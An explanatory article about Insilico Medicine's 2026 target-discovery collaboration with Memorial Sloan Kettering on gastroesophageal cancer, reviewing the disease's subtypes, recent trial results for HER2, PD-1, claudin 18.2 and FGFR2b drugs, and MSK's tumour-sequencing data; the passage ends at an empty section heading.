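# The Insilico Medicine and Memorial Sloan Kettering search for new drug targets in gastroesophageal cancer

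## What did Insilico and Memorial Sloan Kettering agree to do?

In February 2026 Insilico Medicine, a company that uses artificial intelligence to discover drugs, announced a research agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK), a cancer hospital and research centre in New York. The partners want to find new therapeutic targets for gastroesophageal cancer (GEC), which is cancer of the stomach, the oesophagus or the junction between them. A therapeutic target is a molecule, usually a protein, that a drug acts on to treat a disease. MSK contributes molecular and clinical data from its patients, and Insilico analyses them with PandaOmics, its software for ranking genes and proteins as possible drug targets.

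Almost everything public about the agreement comes from one press release by Insilico Medicine (2025), whose dateline is a year too early. At MSK, Yelena Janjigian oversees the work. She is chief of gastrointestinal oncology and founding director of a research programme called the GEC Therapeutics Accelerator. Patrick Evans, a senior project manager in her laboratory, leads the project and coordinates its scientific and operational sides. Insilico named no counterpart of its own to Evans, and it announced no drug or clinical trial. The trade magazine Drug Target Review ran an account that follows the release closely and adds no facts, but it softened Insilico's claim to have "significantly improved" the efficiency of preclinical drug development, writing that the company had "sought to improve" it.

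### Finding a target and designing a drug

Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, shows the difference between a target and a drug. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. The company first chose a target, an enzyme called TNIK, because its chemists needed one before they could design a drug. They then made rentosertib, which blocks TNIK.

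Insilico Medicine's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) divides drug discovery into steps. The first is target identification, which means finding and validating a molecule that plays a key role in the disease and that a drug can bind. Chemists then screen for hits, which are compounds with measurable activity against the target. They turn hits into leads by improving their potency, their selectivity and the way the body handles them. They refine the leads until one is good enough to become a preclinical candidate, the molecule that goes into the safety studies required before any test in people. The agreement with MSK is mainly about the first step. A mistake there wastes the later work, because even a well-designed molecule won't treat the disease if it blocks the wrong protein.

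A useful target must matter to the disease and be druggable, meaning that a drug can plausibly change its activity. Many genes meet only one of these conditions. Some tumours, for example, have lost a gene called MTAP. The loss is easy to see in the tumour's DNA, but a drug can't block a protein that is absent. Cells without MTAP depend unusually heavily on another protein, MAT2A, so a drug that blocks MAT2A should hurt those cells more than healthy ones. Insilico is testing such a drug, ISM3412, in an early clinical trial. Target discovery takes more than a list of a tumour's mutations, partly because the target can be something other than the damaged gene, as it is here.

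### What the data measure

Researchers use the word "omics" for measurements of many molecules of one kind at once. MSK is contributing three sorts.

Genomic data describe DNA. In a tumour, they show where the sequence has changed and which genes the cells have lost or copied too many times. Transcriptomic data describe RNA, the working copies that a cell makes of its genes. The amount of RNA from a gene measures how active that gene is. Proteomic data describe proteins, which carry out most of a cell's functions and are what most drugs bind.

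These measurements often disagree. A tumour may carry ten copies of a gene and still make a normal amount of its protein, for instance because the cell breaks down the surplus. Another gene may look normal in the DNA while the cell transcribes it at many times the usual rate. Someone with only the genomic data would overrate the first gene as a target and miss the second.

MSK is also contributing cohorts, which are defined groups of patients whose samples and medical histories researchers study together. Because each sample comes with a history, an analyst can look for proteins that are abundant in tumours that stopped responding to a treatment, or genes that are active in patients who died early. These findings are associations. A protein may be plentiful because it drives the tumour or because the tumour's growth happens to switch it on, and analysts usually cannot tell which from the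 data alone. To find out, researchers have to change the protein's activity in living cells or animals and see whether the disease changes with it, which is called target validation.

### The two parties

Alex Zhavoronkov founded Insilico in 2014 and is still its chairman, as well as co-chief executive with Feng Ren. According to its interim report, the company earns money by licensing some of its own drug candidates to larger firms, developing others jointly while keeping part of the rights, and doing discovery work for pharmaceutical companies without keeping any rights. It also sells subscriptions to its software, including PandaOmics, but these brought in only US$2.7 million of its US$106.3 million revenue in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest came from upfront payments on new deals, which took the company from a loss of US$19.2 million in the first half of 2025 to a profit of US$35.5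 million a year later. Insilico warns that project-based work offers "no guarantee or clear visibility on future revenue generation".

Insilico's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 30 December 2025 at HK$24.05 each. The sale, including extra shares that the company issued in January, raised about HK$2.35 billion after costs. By 22 June 2026 the price had risen 35 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). By mid-August the company counted 33 preclinical candidates. Rentosertib had entered a phase III trial in China in July, the large kind of trial that regulators look to for approval. Several of the company's programmes are for cancer, including breast cancer, mesothelioma and tumours with changes in the gene KRAS. Its chart of selected programmes does not name cancer of the stomach or oesophagus, although some entries are listed only as "solid tumors" and could include patients with GEC.

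The announcement of the MSK agreement ends with figures on speed. Insilico wrote that between 2021 and 2024 it nominated 20 preclinical candidates, taking 12 to 18 months over each on average, compared with the usual four and a half years, and making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. These figures are not a timetable for the GEC project. The release counts the 12 to 18 months from "project initiation", while the interim report counts them from "target discovery". These starting points differ when a project begins with a well-known target, as some of Insilico's do. One of its programmes, for example, acts on GLP-1R, the receptor behind the current generation of weight-loss drugs. The figures are probably best read as a measure of how fast the company's chemists work once they have a target, a stage the MSK project has not reached.

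MSK is a much older and larger institution, and it treats patients as well as doing research. According to the research pages that surround Memorial Sloan Kettering's *ESMO 2026 Research Roundup*, the Sloan Kettering Institute has more than 100 laboratories in basic and translational research, while researchers at Memorial Hospital concentrate on clinical cancer research and population health. Janjigian belongs to the clinical side. The accelerator's web page, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *GCTA*, lists Janjigian as first author of CheckMate 649, a large trial of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab with chemotherapy in advanced GEC.

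The same page shows that MSK was already searching for targets before the collaboration with Insilico. Janjigian's group describes its purpose as identifying and prioritising new drug targets, and it lists AI among its methods, along with genomics, proteomics and digital pathology. Much of its work concerns HER2, a receptor on the surface of some tumour cells that passes on signals to grow, and how tumours become resistant to drugs against it. Another MSK scientist, Francisco Sánchez-Vega, applies machine learning to several types of omics data on GEC to model how patients respond to treatment. A target that PandaOmics ranks highly may therefore be one that MSK's researchers have already looked at, and the collaboration would add most by finding targets they have not.

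### The announced order of work

Insilico listed the project's stages in order but gave no dates. At the time of the release, the partners were at the start, gathering data, checking its quality and integrating it.

Quality control and data integration are slow but important. A hospital collects tumour samples over many years, and laboratories process them with different machines and chemicals. Suppose one laboratory handled most of the stomach tumours and another most of the oesophageal ones. Software comparing the two groups would find hundreds of differences, and some would come from the laboratories rather than the tumours. Quality control means looking for these artefacts, correcting them where possible and discarding samples that can't be corrected. Integration means linking each patient's DNA, RNA and protein measurements to one another and to the medical record. Errors missed in either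 step can later look like promising drug targets.

The next steps are hypothesis generation, target ranking and what Insilico calls "detailed biological investigation". A hypothesis here is a proposal that a particular protein helps a particular subtype of GEC to grow, spread or resist treatment, so that blocking it would help the patient. PandaOmics then ranks the candidate genes by how promising each looks as a drug target for the disease. The biological investigation presumably includes laboratory experiments, but Insilico has not described them or said who will do them. MSK is equipped to do such work, as Janjigian's group routinely tests its findings in organoids, which are miniature tumours grown from a patient's cells, and in xenografts, which are pieces of human tumour growing in mice.

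After that the project "supports the evaluation and advancement" of the targets for different types of drug, including small molecules and biologics. Small molecules are the chemical compounds found in most pills, and many of them can get inside a cell. Biologics are large molecules such as antibodies, which living cells produce and which mostly act on proteins at the cell's surface or outside it. A target's location therefore largely determines what kind of drug could reach it. Insilico has worked mostly on small molecules, and every programme in its chart is for a drug taken by mouth unless marked otherwise. It has software for designing antibodies and other biologics, but it would have less experience to draw on if a target on the surface of GEC cells called for an antibody.

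Insilico describes the later items on the list in less definite terms. It describes the data work as current, writes that later phases "anticipate" hypotheses and rankings, and uses only the word "supports" for drug development. There is no promised number of targets and no commitment to make a drug against any of them, and the financial terms are undisclosed.

### The date of the announcement and the news since

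Insilico issued the release on 17 February 2026, although the dateline gives the year as 2025. The dateline must be wrong, because the release includes the company's Hong Kong stock code, 3696.HK, and Insilico's shares were not listed until ten months after February 2025. As of December 2026, less than ten months have passed since the announcement, but anyone who trusts the dateline will think the partners have been at work for almost two years and may wonder why they have nothing to show.

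The latest public mention of the project appears to be in the 2025 results that Insilico Medicine (2026) released on 29 March 2026. The release lists MSK and the drug company ASKA Pharma under "target discovery collaborations", separately from the drug discovery collaborations with Eli Lilly, Servier and others. This confirms that the agreement is for target discovery, but the mention includes no news of progress.

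Insilico's other reports to investors do not mention the project. The business review in Insilico Medicine's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026), published on the same day as the March release, discusses the company's partnerships without naming MSK, as does the business review in the full annual report, published in April. The management discussion in the interim report, which covers events up to 14 August 2026, does not mention the project either. Insilico Medicine's *Commercialization Roadmap Validated with Three-digit Million-dollar Revenue* (2026), a release of 26 August, also omits it from a month-by-month list of the year's deals; the February entry is an agreement with China Medical System. In June 2026, the MSK accelerator's page named four collaborators (two within MSK, one in Italy and one in South Korea), but not Insilico.

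None of these documents shows that the partners have finished integrating the data, produced a ranking or chosen a target. An abstract at a scientific meeting or an answer on an earnings call could have included news that these documents don't. The lack of news is also only weak evidence that the project has stalled. Companies write these reports for shareholders, and an academic collaboration with no announced price was unlikely to get much space in a year when Insilico signed a deal with Lilly worth up to US$2.75 billion. Nine months is also not long for a project that began with collecting and cleaning hospital data.

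## Why do gastroesophageal cancers need new drug targets?

Stomach cancer is the fifth most common cancer in the world. According to *Global cancer statistics 2024*, it accounted for 4.7 per cent of an estimated 20.6 million new cancers in 2024, or about 970,000 cases. About 660,000 people died of it in 2022. Cancer of the oesophagus is rarer but more often fatal, with about 511,000 new cases and 445,000 deaths in 2022.

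Survival depends heavily on how far the cancer has spread. In US cancer registries, about three-quarters of patients whose tumour has not spread beyond the stomach survive for five years, after adjusting for deaths from other causes. The share falls to about a third once the cancer reaches nearby tissue or lymph nodes, and to about 7 per cent once it reaches distant organs. For oesophageal cancer, the figures are roughly 50, 28 and 5 per cent. Surgeons can often remove an early tumour, but early tumours cause few symptoms. More than a third of American patients already have distant spread when they are diagnosed, and doctors treat them mainly with drugs.

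Prevention could probably save more lives than any new drug, but it can't help people who already have advanced cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, projected in *Global projection estimates highlight urgent need for gastric cancer prevention strategies* (2025) that there will be 15.6 million stomach cancers among people born between 2008 and 2017 if nothing changes. It attributed 76 per cent of them to *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that antibiotics can clear.

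### Adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma

GEC includes two main types of cancer. Adenocarcinoma starts in gland cells, which make mucus and other secretions. Nearly all stomach cancers and most cancers of the junction are adenocarcinomas. Squamous cell carcinoma starts in the flat cells that line the oesophagus. It makes up about 85 per cent of oesophageal cancers worldwide, and smoking and alcohol are major causes. In the United States and parts of Europe, adenocarcinoma of the oesophagus is more common, and its main risk factors are obesity and long-standing acid reflux.

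In 2017 The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US programme that catalogued the molecular changes in many cancers, compared squamous tumours and adenocarcinomas of the oesophagus. The squamous tumours looked more like squamous tumours of the head and neck than like the adenocarcinomas, which looked like one type of stomach cancer. An analyst who pooled all oesophageal tumours would therefore mostly rediscover the difference between two kinds of cell. Of the four established or late-stage drug targets, three (HER2, claudin 18.2 and FGFR2b) are targets in adenocarcinoma. Drugs against the fourth, PD-1, also help some patients with squamous tumours.

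### Four subtypes of stomach cancer

In 2014, TCGA studied 295 stomach adenocarcinomas from untreated patients. Its researchers measured the tumours' DNA, RNA, proteins and DNA methylation (chemical tags that can switch genes off), and sorted the tumours into four subtypes. The share of tumours in each subtype comes from *A Clinical Viewpoint on the Use of Targeted Therapy in Advanced Gastric Cancer* (2023).

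| Subtype | Share of tumours | Main alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr virus-positive | 8.8% | Extreme DNA methylation; *PIK3CA* mutations; extra copies of *JAK2* and of the genes for PD-L1 and PD-L2 |
| Microsatellite-unstable | 21.7% | Very many mutations; heavy DNA methylation |
| Genomically stable | 19.7% | Few chromosome changes; mutations in *CDH1* and *RHOA*; fusions of *CLDN18* with another gene |
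| Chromosomally unstable | 49.8% | Wrong numbers of chromosomes; extra copies of genes for growth receptors |

Epstein-Barr virus (EBV) infects most people but rarely causes cancer. Some 80 per cent of EBV-positive stomach tumours have a mutation in *PIK3CA*, a gene in a growth pathway, compared with 3 per cent of chromosomally unstable ones, according to *Prognostic significance of frequent CLDN18-ARHGAP26/6 fusion in gastric signet-ring cell cancer*. *MSI and EBV Positive Gastric Cancer's Subgroups and Their Link with Novel Immunotherapy* lists extra copies of the PD-L1 and PD-L2 genes among the typical changes in EBV-positive tumours. These copies help a tumour hold off immune cells, which made immunotherapy look promising, but there is little evidence so far. In the trials that *Recent advances in immunotherapy and molecular targeted therapy for gastric cancer* reviews, all six EBV-positive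 patients responded to one immunotherapy drug and one of four responded to another.

Microsatellites are short, repetitive stretches of DNA. Cells with faulty DNA repair miscopy them and make errors elsewhere too, so microsatellite-unstable tumours produce many altered proteins that immune cells can recognise as foreign. Patients with these tumours do unusually well on immunotherapy, but the subtype is less common in advanced disease. TCGA found it in 22 per cent of the primary tumours it studied, many of which were still operable. In CheckMate 649, a trial in advanced disease, the share was about 3 per cent.

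Genomically stable tumours are harder to target with drugs. *CDH1* encodes a protein that helps cells stick together, and the mutations usually disable it, so a drug has nothing to block, as with MTAP. The *CLDN18* fusions are rarer, occurring in about 3 per cent of all stomach cancers in the TCGA data, according to *Emerging molecular classifications and therapeutic implications for gastric cancer*. *Molecular biomarkers in gastro-esophageal cancer* describes a follow-up study in which patients with genomically stable tumours had the worst outlook and benefited least from chemotherapy after surgery, while those with chromosomally unstable tumours benefited most. Chromosomally unstable tumours also have the most obvious targets, because a cell with dozens of copies of a receptor gene often depends on that receptor.

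### HER2

Roughly one in five patients with advanced adenocarcinoma of the stomach or gastroesophageal junction has a tumour with too much of the growth receptor HER2. Pathologists stain a biopsy for the protein and grade it from 0 to 3+. A tumour is HER2-positive if it scores 3+, or if it scores 2+ and a second test finds extra copies of the HER2 gene.

Trastuzumab is an antibody that attaches to HER2, weakens its signal and marks the cancer cell for immune attack. In 2010 the ToGA trial compared chemotherapy plus trastuzumab with chemotherapy alone in 594 patients. Median survival, the time by which half the patients had died, was 13.8 months with trastuzumab and 11.1 months without it. The hazard ratio for death was 0.74, meaning that patients on trastuzumab died at about three-quarters the rate of the others over the trial.

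Janjigian led the next advance, the KEYNOTE-811 trial. All 698 patients received trastuzumab and chemotherapy, and half also received pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy drug. In the final analysis, median survival was 20.0 months with pembrolizumab and 16.8 months with a placebo (hazard ratio 0.80). Only patients whose tumours contained some PD-L1, who were the majority, seemed to benefit, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limited its approval to that group.

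Zanidatamab is a newer antibody that binds two different sites on the HER2 receptor. Elimova, Rha and colleagues (2026), in *Zanidatamab + chemotherapy ± tislelizumab for first-line HER2-positive locally advanced, unresectable*, describe how it links neighbouring receptors into clusters. In laboratory studies, cells then pulled more HER2 inside and sent weaker growth signals. The HERIZON-GEA-01 trial tested whether this helps patients by randomly assigning 914 people with untreated, advanced HER2-positive disease to chemotherapy with trastuzumab, with zanidatamab, or with both zanidatamab and the immunotherapy drug tislelizumab.

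The latest results came in October 2026 at the European Society for Medical Oncology congress in Madrid. According to EconoTimes' *Zanidatamab Regimen Shows 39.8% Estimated Three-Year Survival* (2026), median survival was 19.6 months with trastuzumab, 22.9 with zanidatamab and 27.0 with zanidatamab plus tislelizumab. The hazard ratios against trastuzumab were 0.76 for zanidatamab and 0.65 for the combination. An estimated 39.8 per cent of patients on the combination were alive after three years, compared with 22.9 per cent of those on trastuzumab.

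At the first interim analysis, median survival on zanidatamab without tislelizumab had been higher, at 24.4 months, but the advantage over trastuzumab was not statistically significant. The median is a single point on the survival curve and can change with longer follow-up. The hazard ratio takes every death into account, and by October enough patients had died to make the comparison conclusive.

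It's less clear that tislelizumab adds anything. The hazard ratio between the two zanidatamab groups was 0.81 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.00, P = 0.0502). This just missed significance, and the comparison had too few patients to be decisive. *Zanidatamab with and without Tislelizumab in HER2-Positive Gastroesophageal Cancer*, the trial's report in the New England Journal of Medicine, also found severe side effects in 83.3 per cent of patients on the full combination, against 73.8 per cent on zanidatamab and chemotherapy. Lee (2026), in *HERIZON-GEA-01 Zanidatamab Data in HER2-Positive Gastroesophageal Cancer*, favours the full combination until further data count against it. That seems reasonable for patients fit enough to take it, though the results are also consistent with tislelizumab adding almost no benefit.

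The choice of control group is a bigger limitation, and Lee raises it too. When the trial began, the standard treatment was trastuzumab and chemotherapy. Many patients would now get pembrolizumab as well, and nobody has compared that regimen directly with zanidatamab. Comparing the 27.0 months with the 20.0 in KEYNOTE-811 would overstate zanidatamab's advantage, because patients on trastuzumab and chemotherapy alone also lived almost three months longer in the newer trial.

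The amount of HER2 also matters. About a sixth of the tumours scored 2+ for HER2 and qualified by gene copy number. In this subgroup, the disease progressed sooner on zanidatamab and chemotherapy than on trastuzumab and chemotherapy, with a hazard ratio of 1.73 in Elimova and colleagues' first analysis, though each arm had only about 50 patients. When the FDA approved zanidatamab and chemotherapy with and without tislelizumab in August 2026, it still limited the regimen without tislelizumab to 3+ tumours.

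### PD-1 and PD-L1

PD-1 is a brake on immune cells. When a protein called PD-L1 on another cell binds to it, the immune cell becomes less active, and many tumours use this to protect themselves. Nivolumab, pembrolizumab and tislelizumab are antibodies that bind to PD-1 so that PD-L1 can't. They target the patient's immune cells, which is partly why the same drugs work in many cancers.

Janjigian's trial CheckMate 649 made nivolumab a standard treatment for advanced adenocarcinoma. It compared nivolumab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone in 1,581 patients without known HER2-positive tumours. The main analysis covered the 955 patients (60 per cent) with a PD-L1 score of at least 5, meaning at least 5 PD-L1-bearing cells, tumour or immune, per 100 tumour cells. Median survival in this group was 14.4 months with nivolumab and 11.1 without, and the hazard ratio was 0.71. Among patients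 who scored below 5, the hazard ratio was 0.94, so they gained little or nothing.

PD-L1 is still a crude guide to who will benefit. Pathologists can disagree about the score, and it can vary between parts of a tumour. In the first HERIZON-GEA-01 analysis, contrary to expectations, the combination that included tislelizumab did better against trastuzumab in patients with almost no PD-L1 (hazard ratio 0.49) than in the rest (0.82). In the results presented at ESMO, the estimated effect of adding tislelizumab to zanidatamab was nearly the same in both groups. Microsatellite instability predicts benefit much better. Among the 44 patients in CheckMate 649 with unstable tumours, median survival was about three years on nivolumab, compared with one year on chemotherapy alone.

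### Claudin 18.2

The protein claudin 18.2 helps seal the cells of the stomach lining together. In healthy tissue it lies mostly in the tight junctions between cells, where antibodies can't easily reach it. Tumour cells lose this orderly arrangement, which exposes the protein. The antibody zolbetuximab attaches to the exposed protein and recruits the immune system to attack the tumour cells.

Two trials, SPOTLIGHT and GLOW, established zolbetuximab as a first-line treatment for HER2-negative disease. Both admitted only patients with moderate or strong claudin staining in at least 75 per cent of tumour cells. About 38 per cent of those screened met this threshold. In SPOTLIGHT, which enrolled 565 patients, median survival was 18.2 months with zolbetuximab and 15.5 months with a placebo (hazard ratio 0.75). In GLOW, which enrolled 507 patients and used a different chemotherapy, it was 14.4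 and 12.2 months (hazard ratio 0.77).

At ESMO in 2026, investigators reported trials of two antibody-drug conjugates, which are antibodies that carry a toxic drug into cells bearing their target. Both trials enrolled patients whose cancer had grown despite earlier treatment. One of them, G-HOPE-001, tested arcotatug tavatecan as a third or later treatment in 460 patients in China and Japan, most of whom would otherwise have received irinotecan, an old chemotherapy drug. Median survival was 10.2 months for patients on the conjugate and 6.9 months for the others, with a hazard ratio of 0.57, according to OncLive's *Arcotatug Tavatecan Improves Survival in CLDN18.2+ Advanced Gastric or GEJ Adenocarcinoma* (2026). Tumours shrank substantially in 37.4 per cent of patients on the conjugate and 7.7 per cent of the others.

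CLARITY-Gastric01, the trial of sonesitatug vedotin, is harder to interpret. Its investigators accepted tumours with claudin 18.2 in as few as 25 per cent of cells, at any intensity. OncLive's *CLARITY-Gastric01 Shows OS Benefit With Sonesitatug Vedotin in Pretreated CLDN18.2+ Gastroesophageal Carcinoma* (2026) reports that among patients on at least their third treatment, median survival was 10.0 months with the conjugate and 5.0 with standard drugs, a hazard ratio of 0.47. But the trial missed its other main goal, a significant delay in the cancer's growth. Across all patients, the median time to progression was 4.2 months with the conjugate and 3.8 with standard drugs. It's odd that the drug extended life so much but delayed growth so little, and the results don't explain why.

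Rui-Hua Xu, who led the trial, called the drug a potential new standard for second-line or later treatment. The evidence for second-line use looks weak so far, with a hazard ratio of 0.88 and a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.30 in those patients. One likely reason is that the control group had better drugs available at that stage.

### FGFR2b

Bemarituzumab is an antibody that blocks FGFR2b, another growth receptor, and attracts immune cells. About 16 per cent of patients screened for the main trial had moderate or strong FGFR2b staining in at least a tenth of their tumour cells.

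That trial, FORTITUDE-101, compared chemotherapy with and without bemarituzumab in 547 patients. In the first analysis, median survival among patients above the 10 per cent threshold was 17.9 months with the drug and 12.5 without, with a hazard ratio of 0.61. With longer follow-up, the medians were 14.5 and 13.2 months and the hazard ratio was 0.82, with a confidence interval that included no benefit. Many patients also developed problems with the cornea, the clear front of the eye. FGFR2b may still be a useful target in tumours that have a lot of it, but on these results doctors have little reason to use bemarituzumab now.

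### Why treatment still fails

Even in the best of these trials, most patients die within three years. One cause is that often only some of a tumour's cells carry the drug's target. A pathologist might find HER2 in 60 per cent of the cells in a biopsy and call the tumour positive. Trastuzumab then kills many of those cells and leaves the other 40 per cent to grow. The biopsy may also mislead, because it samples a few millimetres of one tumour in a patient who may have a dozen. In the PANGEA trial, profiling a metastasis as well as the original tumour changed the planned treatment for 9 of 28 patients.

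Tumours can also lose HER2 during treatment. GASTHER3, a Korean study, took new biopsies from 48 patients whose HER2-positive cancer had progressed on HER2 treatment, and 14 were no longer HER2-positive. In T-ACT, a Japanese trial, 11 of 16 retested patients had lost HER2. These groups are small, and some of the apparent loss may reflect a biopsy from a different spot. If the loss is real, it would help explain why T-ACT found no benefit from continuing trastuzumab after the cancer had progressed.

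A tumour can resist a drug even when it still has the drug's target. When HER2 switches on a growth pathway, a mutation in a gene further down the pathway, such as *KRAS* or *PIK3CA*, can keep the pathway running while a drug blocks HER2. A stronger HER2 antibody may not help patients with these tumours, but a drug against the downstream protein might.

Then there are patients with no usable biomarker. Their number depends on how much the biomarkers overlap. Take 100 patients with advanced adenocarcinoma, of whom 20 are HER2-positive. Suppose that 60 per cent of the other 80 have a PD-L1 score of at least 5, as in CheckMate 649. Suppose too that 40 per cent are positive for claudin 18.2, which lies between the 38 per cent in the zolbetuximab trials and the 47.6 per cent that OncLive gives for G-HOPE-001. If the two biomarkers occur independently, the patients divide like this:

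| Biomarkers | Patients |
|---|---|
| HER2-positive | 20 |
| HER2-negative, with PD-L1 and claudin 18.2 | 19 |
| HER2-negative, with PD-L1 only | 29 |
| HER2-negative, with claudin 18.2 only | 13 |
| None of the three | 19 |

A drug against FGFR2b, if it worked, would cover perhaps 3 of the remaining 19 patients and leave 16 with chemotherapy alone. The figure of 19 depends on the assumption that the biomarkers occur independently of each other. In the GLOW trial, only about 22 per cent of patients with claudin 18.2 had a PD-L1 score of 5 or more. If that held generally, the biomarkers would overlap less and together miss only about 7 patients. But doctors may have steered patients with high scores towards nivolumab instead of GLOW, so the true figure is probably between 7 and 19.

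A larger group of patients die within three years even though they have a biomarker that matches an existing drug. If the 20 HER2-positive patients do as well as those on the best HERIZON-GEA-01 regimen, 8 will be alive after three years. Of the 48 others with a high PD-L1 score, about 10 will be alive, based on the 21 per cent three-year survival in CheckMate 649. About 50 of these 68 patients will therefore have died. On these numbers, more patients would benefit from a target that matters after the first drug has failed than from one that reaches patients whom current drugs leave out, although new targets are usually presented as a way to reach the second group.

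### New targets or better drugs for old ones

The 2026 results are a good argument for staying with known targets. HER2 has been a target in stomach cancer since 2010, and zanidatamab still improved on trastuzumab by about as much as trastuzumab had improved on chemotherapy alone. Results with the claudin 18.2 conjugates suggest that some of the problems above lie with the drugs rather than the target. In CLARITY-Gastric01, the survival benefit was about the same in patients with claudin 18.2 in 25 to 75 per cent of their tumour cells (hazard ratio 0.63) as in those with more (0.59). Some conjugates release a drug that can leak into neighbouring cells and kill them even if they lack the target, which would partly solve the problem of uneven tumours.

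A second drug against the same target can also work after the first has failed, as long as the tumor still has the target. In G-HOPE-001, patients who had already received a claudin 18.2 drug could join only if a new biopsy still showed the protein. Arcotatug tavatecan had a hazard ratio of 0.39 in this group, though the group had only 34 patients. In DESTINY-Gastric04, patients similarly needed a new HER2-positive biopsy after trastuzumab. Median survival was 14.7 months with the HER2 conjugate trastuzumab deruxtecan, compared with 11.4 months with standard treatment.

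New targets have a poor record in this disease. MET is a growth receptor that some stomach tumours overproduce, and patients with more of it tend to do worse, so it seemed a sensible target. In the RILOMET-1 trial, 609 patients with MET-positive tumours received chemotherapy with or without rilotumumab, an antibody that blocks the molecule that activates MET. Patients given rilotumumab survived a median of 8.8 months, compared with 10.7 months for those who didn't receive it. TIGIT, another protein that restrains immune cells, is a more recent disappointment. The small EDGE-Gastric trial combined domvanalimab, an antibody against TIGIT, with a PD-1 drug and chemotherapy, and its results looked encouraging in November 2025, according to OncLive's page *Yelena Y. Janjigian, MD*. The following month, the companies behind the drug stopped STAR-221, the large follow-up trial, because patients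 on the combination were not living longer than those on nivolumab and chemotherapy.

Gastroesophageal cancers need new drug targets because even the best HER2 or claudin drug won't help patients whose tumours never had the protein or have lost it. Drugs against these targets may also work poorly at some tumour sites. In CLARITY-Gastric01, the hazard ratio for patients with tumours of the junction or oesophagus was 1.08. In the first HERIZON-GEA-01 analysis, the ratio for the full combination was 1.14 in junction tumours, compared with 0.63 in stomach tumours. Chance could explain both results, because the confidence intervals for survival were wide, and the HERIZON-GEA-01 regimens did delay progression in junction tumours. Still, the results are a reason to study tumours from different sites separately, which a project with enough samples could do.

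The two approaches also overlap. Claudin 18.2 was itself a new target not long ago, and researchers chose it more for where it appears than for what it does. That is often enough for a conjugate, which needs a protein that is plentiful on tumour cells and scarce on healthy cells the body can't spare, even if the protein doesn't drive the cancer. Proteins inside the cell, such as those that keep a growth pathway running after HER2 treatment fails, are harder to qualify as targets because they must matter to the tumour's survival. RILOMET-1 showed how easily a plausible candidate can fail that test. For a search like Insilico's, surface proteins are probably the safer choice, but proteins inside the cell could help more of the 50 patients who die despite having a matched drug.

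## What does each side contribute, and on what terms?

MSK has tumours from patients who took cancer drugs and records of what happened to those patients. Researchers need both to learn why a cancer stops responding to a drug that once worked. Insilico contributes its PandaOmics software and a team to run it. Insilico says the software combines more than 20 models and draws on biomedical texts as well as omics data. The company described MSK's data only in general terms, as "high quality" and "deeply annotated". MSK's own publications describe its DNA data in much more detail than its RNA or protein data.

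### A test for 505 genes

Much of MSK's tumour data comes from MSK-IMPACT, a sequencing test that the hospital launched in 2014 and now offers as part of routine care. The laboratory compares DNA from the tumour with DNA from the patient's normal tissue, usually white blood cells, to find changes specific to the cancer. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *What Is MSK-IMPACT?*, the test covers the exons, or protein-coding parts, of 505 genes. It detects small mutations, lost or extra copies of genes, rearrangements and microsatellite instability. The FDA reviewed an earlier version in 2017 and found it more than 99 per cent accurate and able to detect mutations present in about 5 per cent of the DNA copies in a sample, according to Targeted Oncology's *IMPACT Tumor Profiling Assay Receives FDA Approval*.

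The test leaves out more than 97 per cent of the about 20,000 protein-coding genes that people have. MSK's researchers chose the 505 it covers because they already knew that these genes matter in cancer. That suits a doctor choosing among existing drugs, but it seriously limits a search for new targets, because a gene that nobody has linked to cancer isn't on the panel. The panel can still help indirectly by showing which tumours share a known alteration. An analyst can then look in other data for proteins that those tumours depend on, as cells without MTAP depend on MAT2A.

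MSK has partly filled the gap. In 2018 it began sequencing the whole exome (the exons of all genes) in DNA left over from earlier MSK-IMPACT tests. MSK's *Marie-Josée and Henry R. Kravis Center for Molecular Oncology* describes this project and a second test, MSK-ACCESS, which checks 146 genes for changes in the DNA that tumours shed into the blood. Because blood can contain DNA from several tumours, the test may detect a mutation that a biopsy of one tumour would miss.

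None of these tests measures RNA or protein. A search through DNA alone would probably never have singled out claudin 18.2, for example, because its gene looks normal in most of the tumours that display the protein.

### What MSK has published on these cancers

Janjigian, Sanchez-Vega and colleagues (2017), in *Genetic predictors of response to systemic therapy in esophagogastric cancer*, sequenced tumours from patients with metastatic disease and compared the results with how the patients responded to treatment. Patients whose tumours had more copies of the HER2 gene benefited more from trastuzumab. The researchers also found several possible causes of resistance to the drug. Some resistant tumours had come to consist of cells without the extra copies, some had lost a segment of the HER2 gene called exon 16, and others had additional mutations in growth pathways.

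In ovarian cancer, tumours with homologous recombination deficiency, a fault in DNA repair, are often sensitive to platinum chemotherapy. Janjigian and colleagues found no such link in GEC, so an analyst can't assume that a biomarker from one cancer will work in another. Microsatellite-unstable tumours responded poorly to chemotherapy and, as in CheckMate 649, did better on immunotherapy. The study's only EBV-positive patient had a lasting, complete response to immunotherapy, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

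In *Defining and targeting esophagogastric cancer genomic subsets with patient-derived xenografts* (2022), a team that included Janjigian and David Solit, who directs MSK's molecular oncology centre, later described the hospital's collection of patient tumours growing in mice. They concluded that the collection reproduces the variety of these cancers. If PandaOmics ranked a target highly for one genetic subset, MSK could look for mice with tumours of that subset and test the target in them.

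Much less is public about the RNA and protein data. Neither Insilico nor Janjigian's group has published the number of patients with these measurements. MSK has combined DNA and RNA data in other diseases. Its list of papers that used MSK-IMPACT includes one from 2022 that did so in rectal cancer. The number of GEC patients with all three kinds of measurement may be the most important unknown in the project, because an analysis that needs all three can use only those patients. If a thousand patients had DNA data and 40 of them had protein data, the analysis could include at most 40 patients.

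Much of MSK's DNA data is already public. The hospital is the largest contributor to Project GENIE, a registry that pools tumour sequencing from 19 cancer centres, and Insilico could have analysed those data without an agreement. The agreement is therefore most valuable for what the public databases lack, namely RNA and protein measurements, data from recent patients and detailed treatment histories.

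### Samples from before and after treatment

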